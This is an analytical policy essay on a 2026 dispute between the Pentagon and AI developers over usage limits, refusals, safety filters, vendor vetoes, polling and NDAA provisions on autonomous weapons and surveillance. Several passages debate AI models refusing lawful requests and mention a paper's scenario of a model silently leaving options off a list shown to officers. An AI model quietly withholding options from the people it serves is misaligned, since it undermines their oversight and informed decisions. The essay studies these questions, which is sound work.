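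The Pentagon also tried to reduce refusals by the model. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports a clause seeking "minimal refusal rates" in a contract document released through the lawsuit. OpenAI says the clause came from a draft, that it rejected the wording and that the final agreement omits it. The evidence is mixed. The Intercept had asked only for final documents, and none it received was marked as a draft. Both sides also signed a paper on 6 February that indicates OpenAI accepted some version of the document. A government lawyer first confirmed that the text with the clause was the signed contract, but withdrew the confirmation hours later. Even on OpenAI's account, the Pentagon had asked for a model that rarely refuses, which goes further than "any lawful use".

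NSPM-11 threatens the most important part of the safety stack, the filters that block requests, because the White House wants no company to be able to "prevent use of" a system on which personnel depend. A company might be able to keep such a filter only with the government's knowledge and approval. A classifier that only flags requests is compatible with the memorandum, and even fits its demand for "controllability", which includes the ability to monitor a system.

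A filter that blocks only unlawful requests enforces the law faster and somewhat more reliably. To protect Americans from lawful mass surveillance, OpenAI would have to block requests that the law permits. According to Astral Codex Ten, this is the only OpenAI safeguard that might work, but it is also the kind of control that agencies must eliminate under NSPM-11. OpenAI said in September that its tools still refuse uses that cross its limits, The Intercept reported. The company has not said publicly whether the Pentagon has sought changes to the stack since June.

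### What the other suppliers accepted

Google's contract is the best known of the others because of a leak to The Information, a technology news site. eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* reports that the parties agree Google's AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons unless there is "appropriate human oversight and control". The weapons clause expressly covers target selection. If that clause were binding, it could be stricter than Anthropic's limit, which let Claude propose targets for an officer to approve.

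But "should not" is weaker than "shall not", and the condition about oversight may apply to surveillance as well as weapons. On that reading, a command could build files on a million residents as long as a suitable official supervised the work. The contract also denies Google any right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making", so Google can object to a lawful use but has no contractual right to block it. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) observed that Google must help adjust its safety settings and filters at the government's request, whereas OpenAI says it keeps full discretion over its own.

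A company in this position can still decline particular projects. Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon drone-swarm programme, according to Tom's Hardware. The withdrawal kept its engineers out of the project but did not restrict what the military does with Gemini, Google's model.

In its 1 May announcement, the Pentagon named SpaceX (which by then included xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. It added Oracle a few hours later, Breaking Defense (2026) reported. All eight had agreed to "lawful operational use" on classified networks. The Pentagon mentioned no restrictions in the announcement and praised developers that "enable the full and effective use of their capabilities".

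| Supplier | What is public about its terms | What it could do about a lawful use it opposes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Extracts, amended on 2 March | Block the use through its safety stack, if its account is right, or terminate if the use breaks the contract |
| xAI | "All lawful uses" | No known power to block |
| Google | Leaked extracts | Object, but not veto |
| Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle | "Lawful operational use" | Unknown |
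| Nvidia and Reflection | "Lawful operational use" | Very little once the military has a copy of the model |

The Intercept found no oversight section in the documents it received on xAI and Google. This is weak evidence that the companies' contracts lack one, because the government had not yet released the contracts for classified networks.

Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle sell computing power and access to other developers' models, so their terms can matter more than the developer's. Before OpenAI dropped its military ban, the Pentagon used OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Azure cloud service, which was not subject to OpenAI's policies, according to TechRadar.

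Nvidia's Nemotron models, which the Pentagon already uses, are open-weight, so Nvidia cannot see what the military does with them. Reflection, a start-up that also plans to release open-weight models, had not released any when the Pentagon chose it. Warren asked Hegseth to explain the choice and to say whether his officials had discussed it with Donald Trump Jr. She also asked for all eight contracts, since the Pentagon had told Congress almost nothing about them. Tillipman, a procurement lawyer, calls governing military AI through such contracts "regulation by contract" and considers it "profoundly inadequate" (Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*).

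### Protests and the effect of a rival's acceptance

Google's leaders stood by the deal despite an open letter from employees opposing it. They told staff in a memo that the company "proudly" works with the military, Fortune (2026) reported. A research scientist at Google DeepMind publicly complained that the company "can't veto usage" and was relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions", according to Axios. There is no public sign that Google changed its terms in response.

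Criticism had more effect on OpenAI, which got the March amendment within days. Timing may partly explain the difference. OpenAI asked for new language just after the Pentagon had broken with the only developer whose models were running on its classified systems. By the time Google signed, xAI and OpenAI had both agreed to supply models for those systems, so the Pentagon had less reason to make concessions. Two contracts are weak evidence for this explanation, and Google may never have asked for stronger terms.

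When a supplier refuses, the government has the trouble of switching and loses whatever advantage that supplier's model had over the next-best one. Each new supplier reduces both problems. On 31 August the Pentagon added Grok and ChatGPT to GenAI.mil, which already offered Gemini (Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Vincent reported that Michael argued for using several models by asking what would have happened if the Pentagon's only model had fallen behind its competitors, a concern that would apply even without the dispute. But being able to switch models easily also lets the military replace a developer that objects.

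Officials may have intended this pressure. Warren cited a New York Times report that they hoped the May agreements would push Anthropic to drop its reservations.

OpenAI says it wanted to calm the conflict, and it asked the Pentagon to offer every laboratory the same terms and to try to resolve its dispute with Anthropic. It could also argue that refusing would have achieved little, because xAI had already signed and the Pentagon would have used Grok with no known limits. That argument is reasonable for one company acting alone, but once every company accepts it, the Pentagon can get whatever terms the least restrictive capable supplier will sign. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all said they opposed domestic mass surveillance. If all three had refused to sign without a binding ban on it, the Pentagon would have found them much harder to replace.

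## The objection that companies should not veto lawful government use

Critics of Anthropic, including some who dislike mass surveillance, object to what they call a vendor veto, a supplier's power to block a lawful government use. They argue that it moves decisions about war and intelligence from elected officials to executives. For example, if OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had jointly refused to supply the Pentagon without a binding ban on domestic mass surveillance, three companies might have settled a question of national policy.

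### The case for leaving the decision to officials

The US military answers to an elected president and to a Congress that funds it, while a chief executive answers to a board. An opinion piece in The Washington Times (2026) argued that a supplier's special ethical rules therefore undermine civilian control of the military. Trump accused Anthropic of trying to make the Pentagon "obey their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution", Breaking Defense reported. In a post reproduced in *Defense secretary Pete Hegseth designates Anthropic a supply chain risk*, Hegseth wrote that the company wanted to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Michael accused Amodei of a "God-complex", The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

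Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons maker Anduril, said in an interview that companies that go beyond the law in choosing whom to work with want a "corporatocracy" (Angelo, 2026, *Palmer Luckey says Silicon Valley has the Pentagon all wrong*). His best point is that someone has to interpret a usage restriction. If a contract allows autonomous weapons only for defence, someone has to decide whether a weapon is defensive when it protects a ship that is taking part in an attack. Whoever decides that is making military policy, and the restriction gives the supplier a say in it.

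More suppliers would mean more such decisions. In Axios' *Luckey says Pentagon could have been "more forceful" against Anthropic* (2026), Luckey warned of a "patchwork" in which officers check each operation against the limits of five different companies.

Michael told Pirate Wires (2026) that when he took over the Pentagon's AI work, he found 25 pages of prohibitions, including one on using Claude to plan missile strikes. He then spent three months putting scenarios to Anthropic, such as hundreds of drones attacking a base while everyone is asleep, or hypersonic missiles that leave 90 seconds to respond. By his account, which Anthropic partly disputes, the company considered exceptions case by case, and he protested that he could not foresee every exception a department of three million people would need. This complaint is stronger against the original 25 pages than against the two limits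 that remained by February, though both scenarios concern one of those limits, on autonomous weapons.

Ben Thompson made a harsher argument in *Anthropic and Alignment*, published in his technology newsletter, Stratechery. He began with Amodei's comparison between selling advanced AI chips to China and selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. If AI will be that powerful, Thompson reasoned, a company that controls it is building a power base that could rival the US military. Anthropic must therefore accept a subservient position, he argued, or the government will destroy the company or remove Amodei. TBPN Digest's *Ben Thompson* (2026) reports that he meant to describe how states behave, not to endorse the Pentagon's conduct.

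Wei and Shu made an academic version of this objection in spring 2026. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* defines "decision sovereignty" as a state's authority over every stage of a decision that AI supports, including which model version the state uses, when the model refuses, and who approves the final action. Wei and Shu point out that a supplier can shape military decisions without bad intentions or open refusals. For example, a model might leave one option off a list of possible responses to an attack. An officer would still make the final choice, but would never see that option or know why it was missing.

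Their paper is conceptual and promotes their own design, so it offers no evidence of how often this happens. It takes the objection further than Luckey did by applying it to trained refusals as well as contract terms. By that standard, OpenAI's safety stack is as objectionable as Anthropic's usage policy.

### Three claims in one objection

The critics' arguments mix three claims: that the state may decline to buy AI with usage restrictions, that suppliers ought not to offer such AI, and that the state may punish a supplier that does. Someone can accept the first and reject the other two. The main premises support them to different degrees:

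| Premise | The state may decline to buy | Suppliers ought not to offer limits | The state may punish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elected officials should decide how the state uses force | Yes | Only if officials cannot buy elsewhere | Only if a law forbids the limits |
| A system must not stop in mid-operation | Yes | Only for limits that could interrupt it | Supports exclusion from the systems at risk, nothing wider |
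| Many sets of limits would be unworkable | Yes | Yes, unless suppliers agree on standard terms | No |
| Powerful AI could make a company a rival to the state | Yes | Partly | Supports regulating all such developers |

Hardly anyone disputes that the Pentagon may buy from another company. Amodei accepted this, and so did the judge who ruled for Anthropic. Lawfare applies the same principle with the politics reversed, arguing that a future president should be able to drop xAI if it refused to support asylum processing or civil rights enforcement. People who admire Anthropic's refusal would probably want that president to be free to switch suppliers.

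The claim that suppliers should not sell models with usage limits depends on the premise that a limit takes a decision away from officials. It does if they have no alternative, but if they can buy a comparable model without the limit, they still make the decision and can decline the restricted model.

Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, accepts much of this claim. In *Clawed*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he wrote that private firms probably should not try to set military policy through contracts, and that the military probably should not agree to it. Luckey's position is less consistent. He told Axios that somebody could probably have obtained "something equivalent to those policies" by raising the matter more tactfully. If so, the principle that companies should not set such limits was not absolute, since equivalent limits would have been acceptable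 from a more tactful supplier.

Ball disagrees with the administration's punishment of Anthropic. He said in The New York Times' *Why the Pentagon Wants to Destroy Anthropic* that it was "perfectly reasonable" for the Pentagon to reject usage restrictions on principle, but he thought it should have responded by cancelling the contract and saying publicly that such terms were unacceptable. It could also have advised its contractors not to accept restrictions from subcontractors, or written a purchasing rule against them for classified AI. If Anthropic would not give way, these steps would have kept Claude out of classified work without labelling the company a potential saboteur.

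Luckey would have reacted more forcefully than Hegseth did, but his appeal to democracy does not justify a harsher response. The Pentagon can decline to buy from a company, and punishing the company as well gives voters no more control over the military. Such punishment mainly discourages other suppliers from offering terms that officials could reject.

The blogger at Birchtree went further and objected that the Pentagon was not invoking any law that elected representatives had passed. That is true of the demand for "any lawful use", which Hegseth made by memorandum, but he based the designation on two laws that Congress had passed. The two courts disagreed about whether those laws covered a contract dispute. Elected officials disagreed too. In a letter on the day of the deadline, Senator Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, called the threats "a chilling abuse of government power" (Office of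 Senator Markey, 2026).

### Whether a supplier could stop a system in mid-operation

After the raid that captured Maduro, Michael wondered what would happen if "some guardrail picked up, some refusal happened" in the next such operation. According to *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026), he took the question to Hegseth, and the Pentagon's leaders realised they depended on one software provider and had no alternative. Michael also said he needed a partner on autonomous weapons who was "not going to wig out in the middle", SecurityWeek reported.

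This is a reasonable fear, but a limit agreed in advance does not by itself stop software during an operation. That happens only if the supplier cuts off access, a filter or trained refusal blocks a request, or an update changes how the model behaves. Anthropic had no technical means to cut off Claude Gov. The podcaster Rob Wiblin says that its contract also ruled out a sudden cut-off, and that the Pentagon accepted the same termination conditions from OpenAI (Wiblin (2026)). Refusals and faulty updates can happen with any supplier's model, including one that the Pentagon bought for "any lawful use".

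A clear limit can even make operations more predictable, because planners know from the start that they need a different system for the forbidden task. Problems arise when the limit is unclear. In Michael's drone scenario, an officer might set an AI-guided laser to fire at whatever approaches the base overnight. If the contract bans weapons that "take humans out of the loop entirely", the officer may not know whether this standing instruction counts as a human in the loop, and there is no time to ask the supplier once the drones are arriving.

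The parties could solve most of this by letting the commander's reading of the contract prevail during an operation. The supplier could object afterwards, and terminate or sue if it thought the Pentagon had broken the terms. The drawback is that the supplier could respond to misuse but not prevent it. This would have been a small concession for Anthropic, since it could not see or stop what the military did with Claude Gov.

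The remaining fear is of dependence on one supplier, and the usual remedy is to add a second. Michael said he wanted every developer's models on the same terms "because I need redundancy". Wei and Shu propose testing whether the mission can continue if one supplier changes its policy, withdraws its service or fails certification. The Pentagon would have failed this test in early 2026. A military that passes it can accept a supplier's limits on use, because it can switch to another supplier.

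Michael's handling of the removal also suggests that he did not expect a sudden failure. According to Axios, he said the Pentagon would extend the six-month phase-out for sensitive operations to avoid putting them at risk. He evidently thought that removing Claude abruptly was more dangerous than continuing to use it under Anthropic's terms.

### Whether declining to sell is a way of governing

Wiblin replies to Luckey that "believe in democracy" can mean that elected leaders should command the military, which Anthropic accepts, or that citizens should do whatever those leaders ask. Wiblin thinks a state that forces people to work on projects they oppose is less democratic for it. Ball makes a similar argument about property. He imagines the military asking Google for the search histories of individual users around the world and threatening to designate the company if it objects. He sees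 no difference in principle between that threat and the one against Anthropic.

Luckey answers that a company's choice of customers can itself be foreign policy, so he will sell to whomever the government says. The principle behind this is sound, because a government can forbid arms sales to its enemies. But that power does not let a government compel sales, and to do that it normally needs a statute such as the Defense Production Act.

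The distinction between selling and governing holds as long as the state has alternatives. The Pentagon replaced Claude in most of its work in about seven months, so Anthropic's refusal delayed and inconvenienced the Pentagon but did not decide what it could do. The distinction was weaker in February, when Claude was the only frontier model on classified systems. If Anthropic had been able to withdraw Claude overnight, it could have constrained military operations regardless of what voters wanted. A supplier in that position should arguably give the state enough time to find a replacement, and Anthropic offered to help with the handover.

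It would fail altogether if one developer moved so far ahead that no other could replace that developer. The leading developer's terms would then work much like law, as Thompson fears. But a developer that had accepted "any lawful use" would have the same power, because it could demand new terms at the next renewal. Thompson's argument is therefore a reason to regulate every developer that might reach that position. Wiblin notes that the government did not act as if it believed the argument. It singled out one company while giving contracts to that company's rivals, and did not propose legislation to address the wider danger.

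### Limits on other military products

In *The Pentagon's War on Anthropic*, Wildeford calls the Pentagon's principle "entirely defensible" and points out that Raytheon does not tell the Pentagon which targets to hit. One Republican voter made a similar argument to the pollster Change Research, comparing Anthropic to a fork maker that forbids customers to use its forks right-handed.

Military suppliers already set limits, however. Ball lists satellite internet services such as Starlink that the military may not use in certain countries, fighter jets certified only for certain conditions, and weapons whose makers keep the rights to the know-how. Both the Biden and Trump administrations had accepted Anthropic's two limits before Hegseth rejected them.

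It does not show that they are wise, and Ball himself identifies the weak point, which is that most familiar limits are technical. A manufacturer may state that it has not certified a jet above a certain altitude, and a pilot who flies higher loses the warranty. Anthropic's terms are closer to an order not to fly that high.

The limit on autonomous weapons is the easier of the two to defend on this ground, because Anthropic's main reason was that current models are too unreliable. Jack Shanahan, a former head of Project Maven, agreed, calling both limits "reasonable" and saying large language models were "not ready for prime time in national security settings", according to OPB's *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards* (2026). But reliability changes, and someone has to judge when it is good enough. Ball thinks political leaders should decide this, not Amodei. A contract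 could meet his objection by ending the limit once the weapon passed a test both sides had agreed on.

No test of that kind could settle the dispute over surveillance, because Anthropic objects to mass surveillance however well the model performs. Its limit is plainly a policy. Tech Policy Press defends this policy as alignment with "longstanding democratic guardrails", since the Constitution and statutes already restrict domestic spying. That defence works for surveillance the law forbids, but the law probably permits files built from purchased data. Anthropic needs a different argument for restricting those files, because it was asking for more than the guardrails require.

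### Independent refusals as a check on power

That argument starts from the fact that repression has always required the cooperation of soldiers and clerks. Astral Codex Ten notes that these people restrain a ruler even when they obey, because a ruler who fears they might refuse has to consider public opinion. If AI does their work, its developers are among the few outsiders left who can refuse.

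Developers are in some ways a poor substitute for soldiers. An army contains hundreds of thousands of people, drawn from the public, who each decide for themselves. In 2026 only a handful of companies could supply a frontier model, and a few executives at each made the decision. A ruler can persuade four chief executives more easily than an army. If all four refuse, they hold a kind of power that no group of soldiers had, which is Thompson's worry. The check works best with many capable suppliers under different owners, but a government can then find a willing one more easily.

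Soldiers have a duty to refuse unlawful orders, but not lawful ones they dislike, whereas Anthropic claimed a right to refuse lawful work. This difference matters less in the cases where refusal is most valuable as a check on power, because a leader trying to entrench himself will usually have a lawyer who calls his orders legal, and courts may take years to rule otherwise.

Not every refusal protects people from the state. A company that would not help process asylum claims would leave applicants without a protection the law gives them. The argument from power concentration supports refusing to help a government watch or coerce people, but it does not justify companies choosing in general which public policies to support. Luckey's patchwork is also a real drawback of independent refusals, because differences between suppliers make them hard to capture but also make it hard to follow all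 their terms. A few narrow limits shared by several companies would reduce that problem, and Anthropic's two limits were plausible candidates.

Wiblin suggests that even a defence secretary might welcome such limits as protection against a less scrupulous successor. But a contract would bind the successor only until they insisted on new terms, and the Trump administration demanded the removal of limits that it had itself accepted.

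### Accountability for secret uses

The objection assumes that voters and courts can hold officials to account, which they can do only if they know what officials are doing. Astral Codex Ten cites a director of national intelligence who testified under oath that the NSA did not collect data on millions of Americans. The agency did hold such data, but the government used "collect" to mean searching a database rather than adding to it. Courts have also declined to hear challenges to the executive's theory that the president has inherent power to order foreign intelligence surveillance, so the theory has become standard without a ruling.

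Thompson concedes part of this point. He describes the NSA as aggressive and creative in deciding what is legal, and writes that one might have hoped telephone companies would take a stand like Anthropic's. This is a large concession, because those companies were also suppliers with unelected executives.

Secrecy weakens the company's position too. The public cannot read most of the contracts, so a developer that agreed to help with an abuse would be as hard to discover as the officials who ordered it. Former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic digs in on maintaining guardrails*, described a lack of trust on both sides. Anthropic doubted that the Pentagon would always use Claude appropriately, and the Pentagon doubted that Anthropic would allow every relevant use. Neither doubt is easy to resolve when the work is classified.

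Weak oversight of officials is a good reason to want another safeguard, but it does not make a company accountable. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) credits Anthropic with resisting "more forcefully than any major AI company has resisted any government", but holds that the underlying question belongs to "legislatures, treaties, and democratic publics". Thompson also wants new laws, and Gruber (2026) replied to him that Congress was the party missing from the affair. Ball agrees that legislation is the proper route, but considers it so unlikely that people who care about an outcome look for other means. He also warns against equating democratic control with control by the government of the day. On this view, a company's limit on use is a stopgap, and the case for it weakens as public oversight improves.

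### What opinion polls asked and found

Wiblin asks whether denying the public restrictions it wants is really democratic. Several American polls from the weeks around the blacklisting are relevant to this question, and their wording matters. They include an Economist/YouGov poll (2026); Morning Consult's *Bipartisan Public Demands Human Control of AI, Opposes Warrantless Surveillance* (2026), which a technology think tank commissioned; Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026); and a poll from the advocacy group Demand Progress (2026).

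| Poll | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Morning Consult, 25 February, 1,976 adults | Should companies be allowed to restrict uses, including domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, or have to give the military full access? | Allow restrictions 53%, full access 29% |
| The Economist/YouGov, 6–9 March, 1,563 adult citizens | Should the military be able to use AI tools "any way it wants", or should companies be able to restrict military use? | Companies may restrict 44%, any way it wants 25%, not sure 32% |
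| Demand Progress, 6–8 March, 1,251 likely voters | Should the government be able to compel "unrestricted access" to AI? | No for military operations 53%, no for analysing citizens' personal data 66% |
| Change Research, 8–12 March, 1,541 registered voters | What should happen if a company does not want the military to use its AI "for certain purposes"? | Company decides 42%, compromise 23%, military may use it anyway 17% |

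None of these four questions presented the Pentagon's actual position, which is "any lawful use". "Any way it wants" is broader, and some people who rejected it might have accepted "any lawful use". Morning Consult's question named two uses that each left more than half of its respondents "very concerned", and naming them probably raised support for the companies. None of the questions covered whether the Pentagon may buy from someone else, which is the least controversial of the three claims.

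Morning Consult found that 47% called penalising Anthropic government overreach, while 29% called it necessary for national security. These views were not deeply held, since 56% had heard little or nothing about the dispute. Opinion also split by party. YouGov reports that Democrats favoured the companies' right to restrict military use by 64% to 10%, while Republicans favoured the military by 47% to 24%. When Change Research described the dispute and named both sides, 47% of voters sided with Anthropic and 31% with Hegseth, but Republicans sided with Hegseth by 62% to 14%.

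Polling counts against Hegseth's charge that Anthropic was putting "Silicon Valley ideology" first, because the restraint it wanted on weapons is popular. In the *AI Military Use Survey topline* (2026) from Americans for Responsible Innovation, 72% supported "requiring that a human operator must approve the use of lethal force" by an AI-powered system. Public support does not give a company authority, though, and voters who later disliked Anthropic's limits could not remove them at an election.

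Polls show public support for the limits but little trust in the companies that set them. Only 15% of Americans trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used, according to research published by Anthropic. When Morning Consult asked whom people trusted most with decisions about AI, 14% chose AI companies, 14% the military, and 22% an independent scientific or ethics board. Many of the Change Research respondents who rejected all the listed answers asked for oversight by Congress.

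## Congress and the attempt to write the limits into law

People on both sides of the Anthropic dispute said that Congress should settle how the military may use AI. Democratic senators then made five proposals between March and June 2026. In June, the Republican-majority Senate Armed Services Committee included much of two of these proposals in its draft of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual bill that sets military policy. The draft would have legally required human supervision of autonomous weapons but was less specific about surveillance. Congress had not yet passed the bill when its final text came out on 8 December.

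### What the senators' bills would ban

The first proposals came within twelve days of the blacklisting. On 11 March, Axios' *Dems drafting AI guardrails for autonomous weapons, domestic spying* (2026) reported that Adam Schiff of California was drafting limits on fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, the subjects of Anthropic's two limits.

Senator Elissa Slotkin of Michigan introduced the AI Guardrails Act on 17 March. According to her office's *Slotkin Legislation Puts Common-sense Guardrails on DOD AI Use Around Lethal Force* (2026), it would stop the Pentagon from using autonomous weapons to kill without human authorisation, and from using AI to spy on Americans or launch nuclear weapons. Her office's *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026) argues that some military decisions must stay with humans however good AI becomes. Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons was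 narrower and rested mainly on the unreliability of current models.

The bill's wording is looser than this summary. Responsible Statecraft, a foreign policy magazine, quotes a ban on autonomous killing "without appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision", which closely follows the undefined standard in Directive 3000.09. The magazine says the surveillance ban covers spying on "individuals or groups in the United States" without a legal reason. An agency that builds files on a city's residents from purchased data probably already has a legal reason, so this ban might add as little to existing law as OpenAI's original contract did. But it would protect everyone living in the country, including immigrants without permanent residence, most of whom OpenAI's amended contract does not cover.

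Senator Kirsten Gillibrand of New York proposed stricter rules on 2 June. Her bill would bar the Pentagon from developing fully autonomous offensive weapons, using AI for domestic mass surveillance, or using AI to launch nuclear weapons or choose their targets, according to her office's *Gillibrand Introduces Groundbreaking New Bill* (2026). The weapons ban goes further than Anthropic's limit, because Anthropic had offered to help with research on making such weapons reliable. But the ban covers only offensive weapons, so someone would still have to decide which weapons count as defensive, the problem Luckey raised about contracts. Under a statute, government lawyers would decide instead of a supplier. Defense One's *New bill aims to regulate military uses of AI* (2026) reported that the bill had no cosponsors and that Gillibrand planned to offer parts of it as amendments to the NDAA.

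Mark Kelly of Arizona introduced a bill on 4 June, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, that would allow autonomous weapons on certain conditions. Commanders and operators would have to be able to understand the situation in which a weapon operates, supervise the weapon, stop it, and keep its use within the law. Before the military fielded a weapon that can select and attack targets unsupervised, the Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation would have to certify that it meets this standard and works reliably. Before that certification, independent testers would have to try to jam, deceive and manipulate the weapon. The Pentagon would have to test it again after any significant software update.

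Kelly's conditions have large exceptions. The bill requires the power to stop a weapon only "when appropriate given system design", and its detailed design rules apply only "to the maximum extent practicable". For example, the army might want a drone that keeps hunting tanks after the enemy jams its radio. No operator could call it back, but the Pentagon could argue that a stop button is not appropriate for a drone designed to work without a radio link. The bill might therefore permit the kind of weapon that Anthropic's limit most clearly forbids. The bill also protects weapons that intercept incoming threats, provided that they operate under human supervision.

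Kelly's bill defines an autonomous weapon as one that can "select and engage" targets on its own. Another bill before Congress uses "identify, select, or engage", so it could also cover a weapon that finds targets by itself but leaves the decision to fire to a person.

### The Senate committee's draft

The Senate committee finished its draft of the NDAA on 10 June. A week earlier, Slotkin had said she expected her bill to be in the base text, the version the committee starts from. She took this as a sign of bipartisan agreement on "reasonable and not overly dictatorial limits", according to NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*.

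The committee mostly followed a bill by Jack Reed, its senior Democrat, and Chris Coons, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). It also took substantial parts of Kelly's bill. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) described his contribution as a provision to keep lethal force under human authority.

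Reed and Coons did not try to keep autonomous weapons out of the military. The full title of their *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* refers to a policy on "maximizing autonomy", and the committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. This probably helped the Republican majority accept the accompanying rules.

Those rules keep the directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but define it more precisely. Human operators must be able to supervise a system, intervene or shut it down, and take manual control if something goes wrong. The system must also keep records of how it selected its targets. The draft would write the directive's requirement to review new weapons into law, so the Pentagon could no longer abolish it by rewriting its own policy.

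One rule in the draft is an outright ban on letting AI decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, which members of both parties had sought in 2023. The draft would still let AI help choose nuclear targets.

Liang found the draft less specific on domestic surveillance than the other Democratic proposals. Rocco reports in *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons* that the draft would require privacy impact assessments. These assessments can expose privacy risks, but officials can usually go ahead after completing one.

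| Proposal | Autonomous weapons | Domestic surveillance | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slotkin, March | No killing without "appropriate" human judgment and supervision | No AI spying on people in the US without a legal reason | No launch by AI |
| Gillibrand, June | No development of offensive fully autonomous weapons | No mass surveillance | No targeting or launch by AI |
| Kelly, June | Allowed once certified | No provision | No provision |
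| Senate committee, June | Allowed with human supervision and testing | Privacy assessments, but less specific than Slotkin's or Gillibrand's limits | No launch decision by AI |

The committee seems to have paid little attention to the contract terms that started the dispute. None of the section titles in *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), the version it sent to the full Senate on 15 June, mentions usage restrictions or "any lawful use". Two sections deal with supply chain risk, but their titles suggest that they cover what information officials need and how officials coordinate, not when the defence secretary may designate a company as such a risk.

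Two other sections would promote competition in AI purchasing and add "alternative models" to the Pentagon's generative AI platform. More suppliers would also make it easier to replace a developer that insists on limits.

### The House version and the final text

The House Armed Services Committee approved its own version of the NDAA in the first week of June (Roll Call, *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee*, 2026). This version left most of the decisions to the Pentagon. The department would have a year to update its policy on autonomous weapons, including Directive 3000.09, and would have to set procedures for identifying the people responsible for authorising, supervising and ending each use of force. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) point out in *The NDAA* that this deadline is much longer than the 90 days in NSPM-11. The Pentagon might therefore have to revise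 the directive twice, first for the president and then for Congress.

The House version was broader than the directive in one respect, because it would extend the policy to mission planning and target selection. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called this a "big change". Neither Directive 3000.09 nor Anthropic's weapons limit restricts software that proposes targets for an officer to approve.

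Outside groups wanted more than either committee had offered. In July, Wilbanks and Ramming Chappell (2026), in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, warned of important gaps in the protection of civilians. In October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* still urged Congress to include robust guardrails in the bill. By mid-October the full House had passed its version, but the Senate's had not moved past committee, according to Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*.

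The two chambers' negotiators then produced a single text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, named after the chairman of the House committee. Its first two titles, on procurement and research, contain several sections on autonomy and AI:

- standards for autonomous weapons that shoot down small drones
- autonomy requirements for unmanned ships
- a trial of automated data security for AI systems
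- a plan for drone-centred reconnaissance units

These sections concern particular equipment and projects. They do not show whether the negotiators kept the Senate committee's main rules, which were in Title XVI of its draft. The research title also has a section on the deputy directors of operational test and evaluation and the availability of annual reports. This could matter if the rules on human judgment survived, because the Senate committee had assigned the operational test and evaluation office to test autonomous weapons.

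The bill was not yet law on 8 December, when Smith (2026) reported in *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* that the House Rules Committee planned to meet on the 4,110-page bill the next day. The Senate wanted to combine it with other legislation, including a measure to fund the government beyond that Friday. Congress has passed an NDAA every year since 1961, so some version was likely to become law.

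### What a statute would add to a contract

A statute would bind the Pentagon whichever model it used, including open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron. The department could not escape a limit by changing suppliers, as it did when Anthropic refused to drop its own limits.

The "any lawful use" clause would help enforce such a law. If Congress forbade the Pentagon to build files on Americans from purchased location records, contracts that permit only lawful uses would no longer permit that one. Suppliers would not have to negotiate a new term or risk being blacklisted for asking. A developer whose filters blocked only what Congress had forbidden could also better answer the charge that it was manipulating its product.

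A ban written by lawmakers would also meet the main objection to a vendor veto, since voters can replace the people who wrote it.

A statute would usually last longer as well, because an administration can demand new contract terms but cannot repeal a law on its own. But the NDAA gives Congress a chance each year to weaken earlier rules, in a bill so long that few members can read all of it. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that detailed rules on autonomous weapons could expire after one or two years, so that Congress has to revisit them. This would help keep obsolete rules from staying in force, but the limits would lapse if Congress failed to agree on new ones.

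### Where the proposals fall short of Anthropic's limits

The Senate committee's draft is most specific about weapons, where it resembles Anthropic's limit. Both rule out a weapon that no human can supervise or stop. They could differ over a swarm of two hundred drones that choose their own targets while one operator monitors them and can call them off. The Senate draft would probably allow the swarm if it passed testing. Anthropic might not, since the operator takes no part in selecting or attacking targets.

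Current law leaves the larger gap on surveillance. Anthropic's limit would have prevented the Pentagon from using Claude to build files on a million residents from purchased data. Gillibrand's proposal came closest to matching that limit, but it had no cosponsors.

The Slotkin, Gillibrand and Kelly bills also apply only to the Pentagon. They would cover the NSA, which is part of the department, but not the FBI or ICE. These civilian agencies have more direct power over people in the United States, and Anthropic's usage policy also restricts their use of its models for surveillance. Even a strict ban on military surveillance would leave them free to carry out similar surveillance under their own rules.

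Waivers could weaken the rules on weapons. Basumallik and colleagues found that the Senate draft did not directly address the existing power to waive Directive 3000.09's senior review, leaving it unclear whether waivers could continue. The fiscal 2026 NDAA already requires the Pentagon to send the defence committees an unclassified notice within 30 days of each waiver, stating the waiver's reason and expected duration. But the weapon may already be in use by then, and the Pentagon need not send another notice if the waiver lasts longer than expected.

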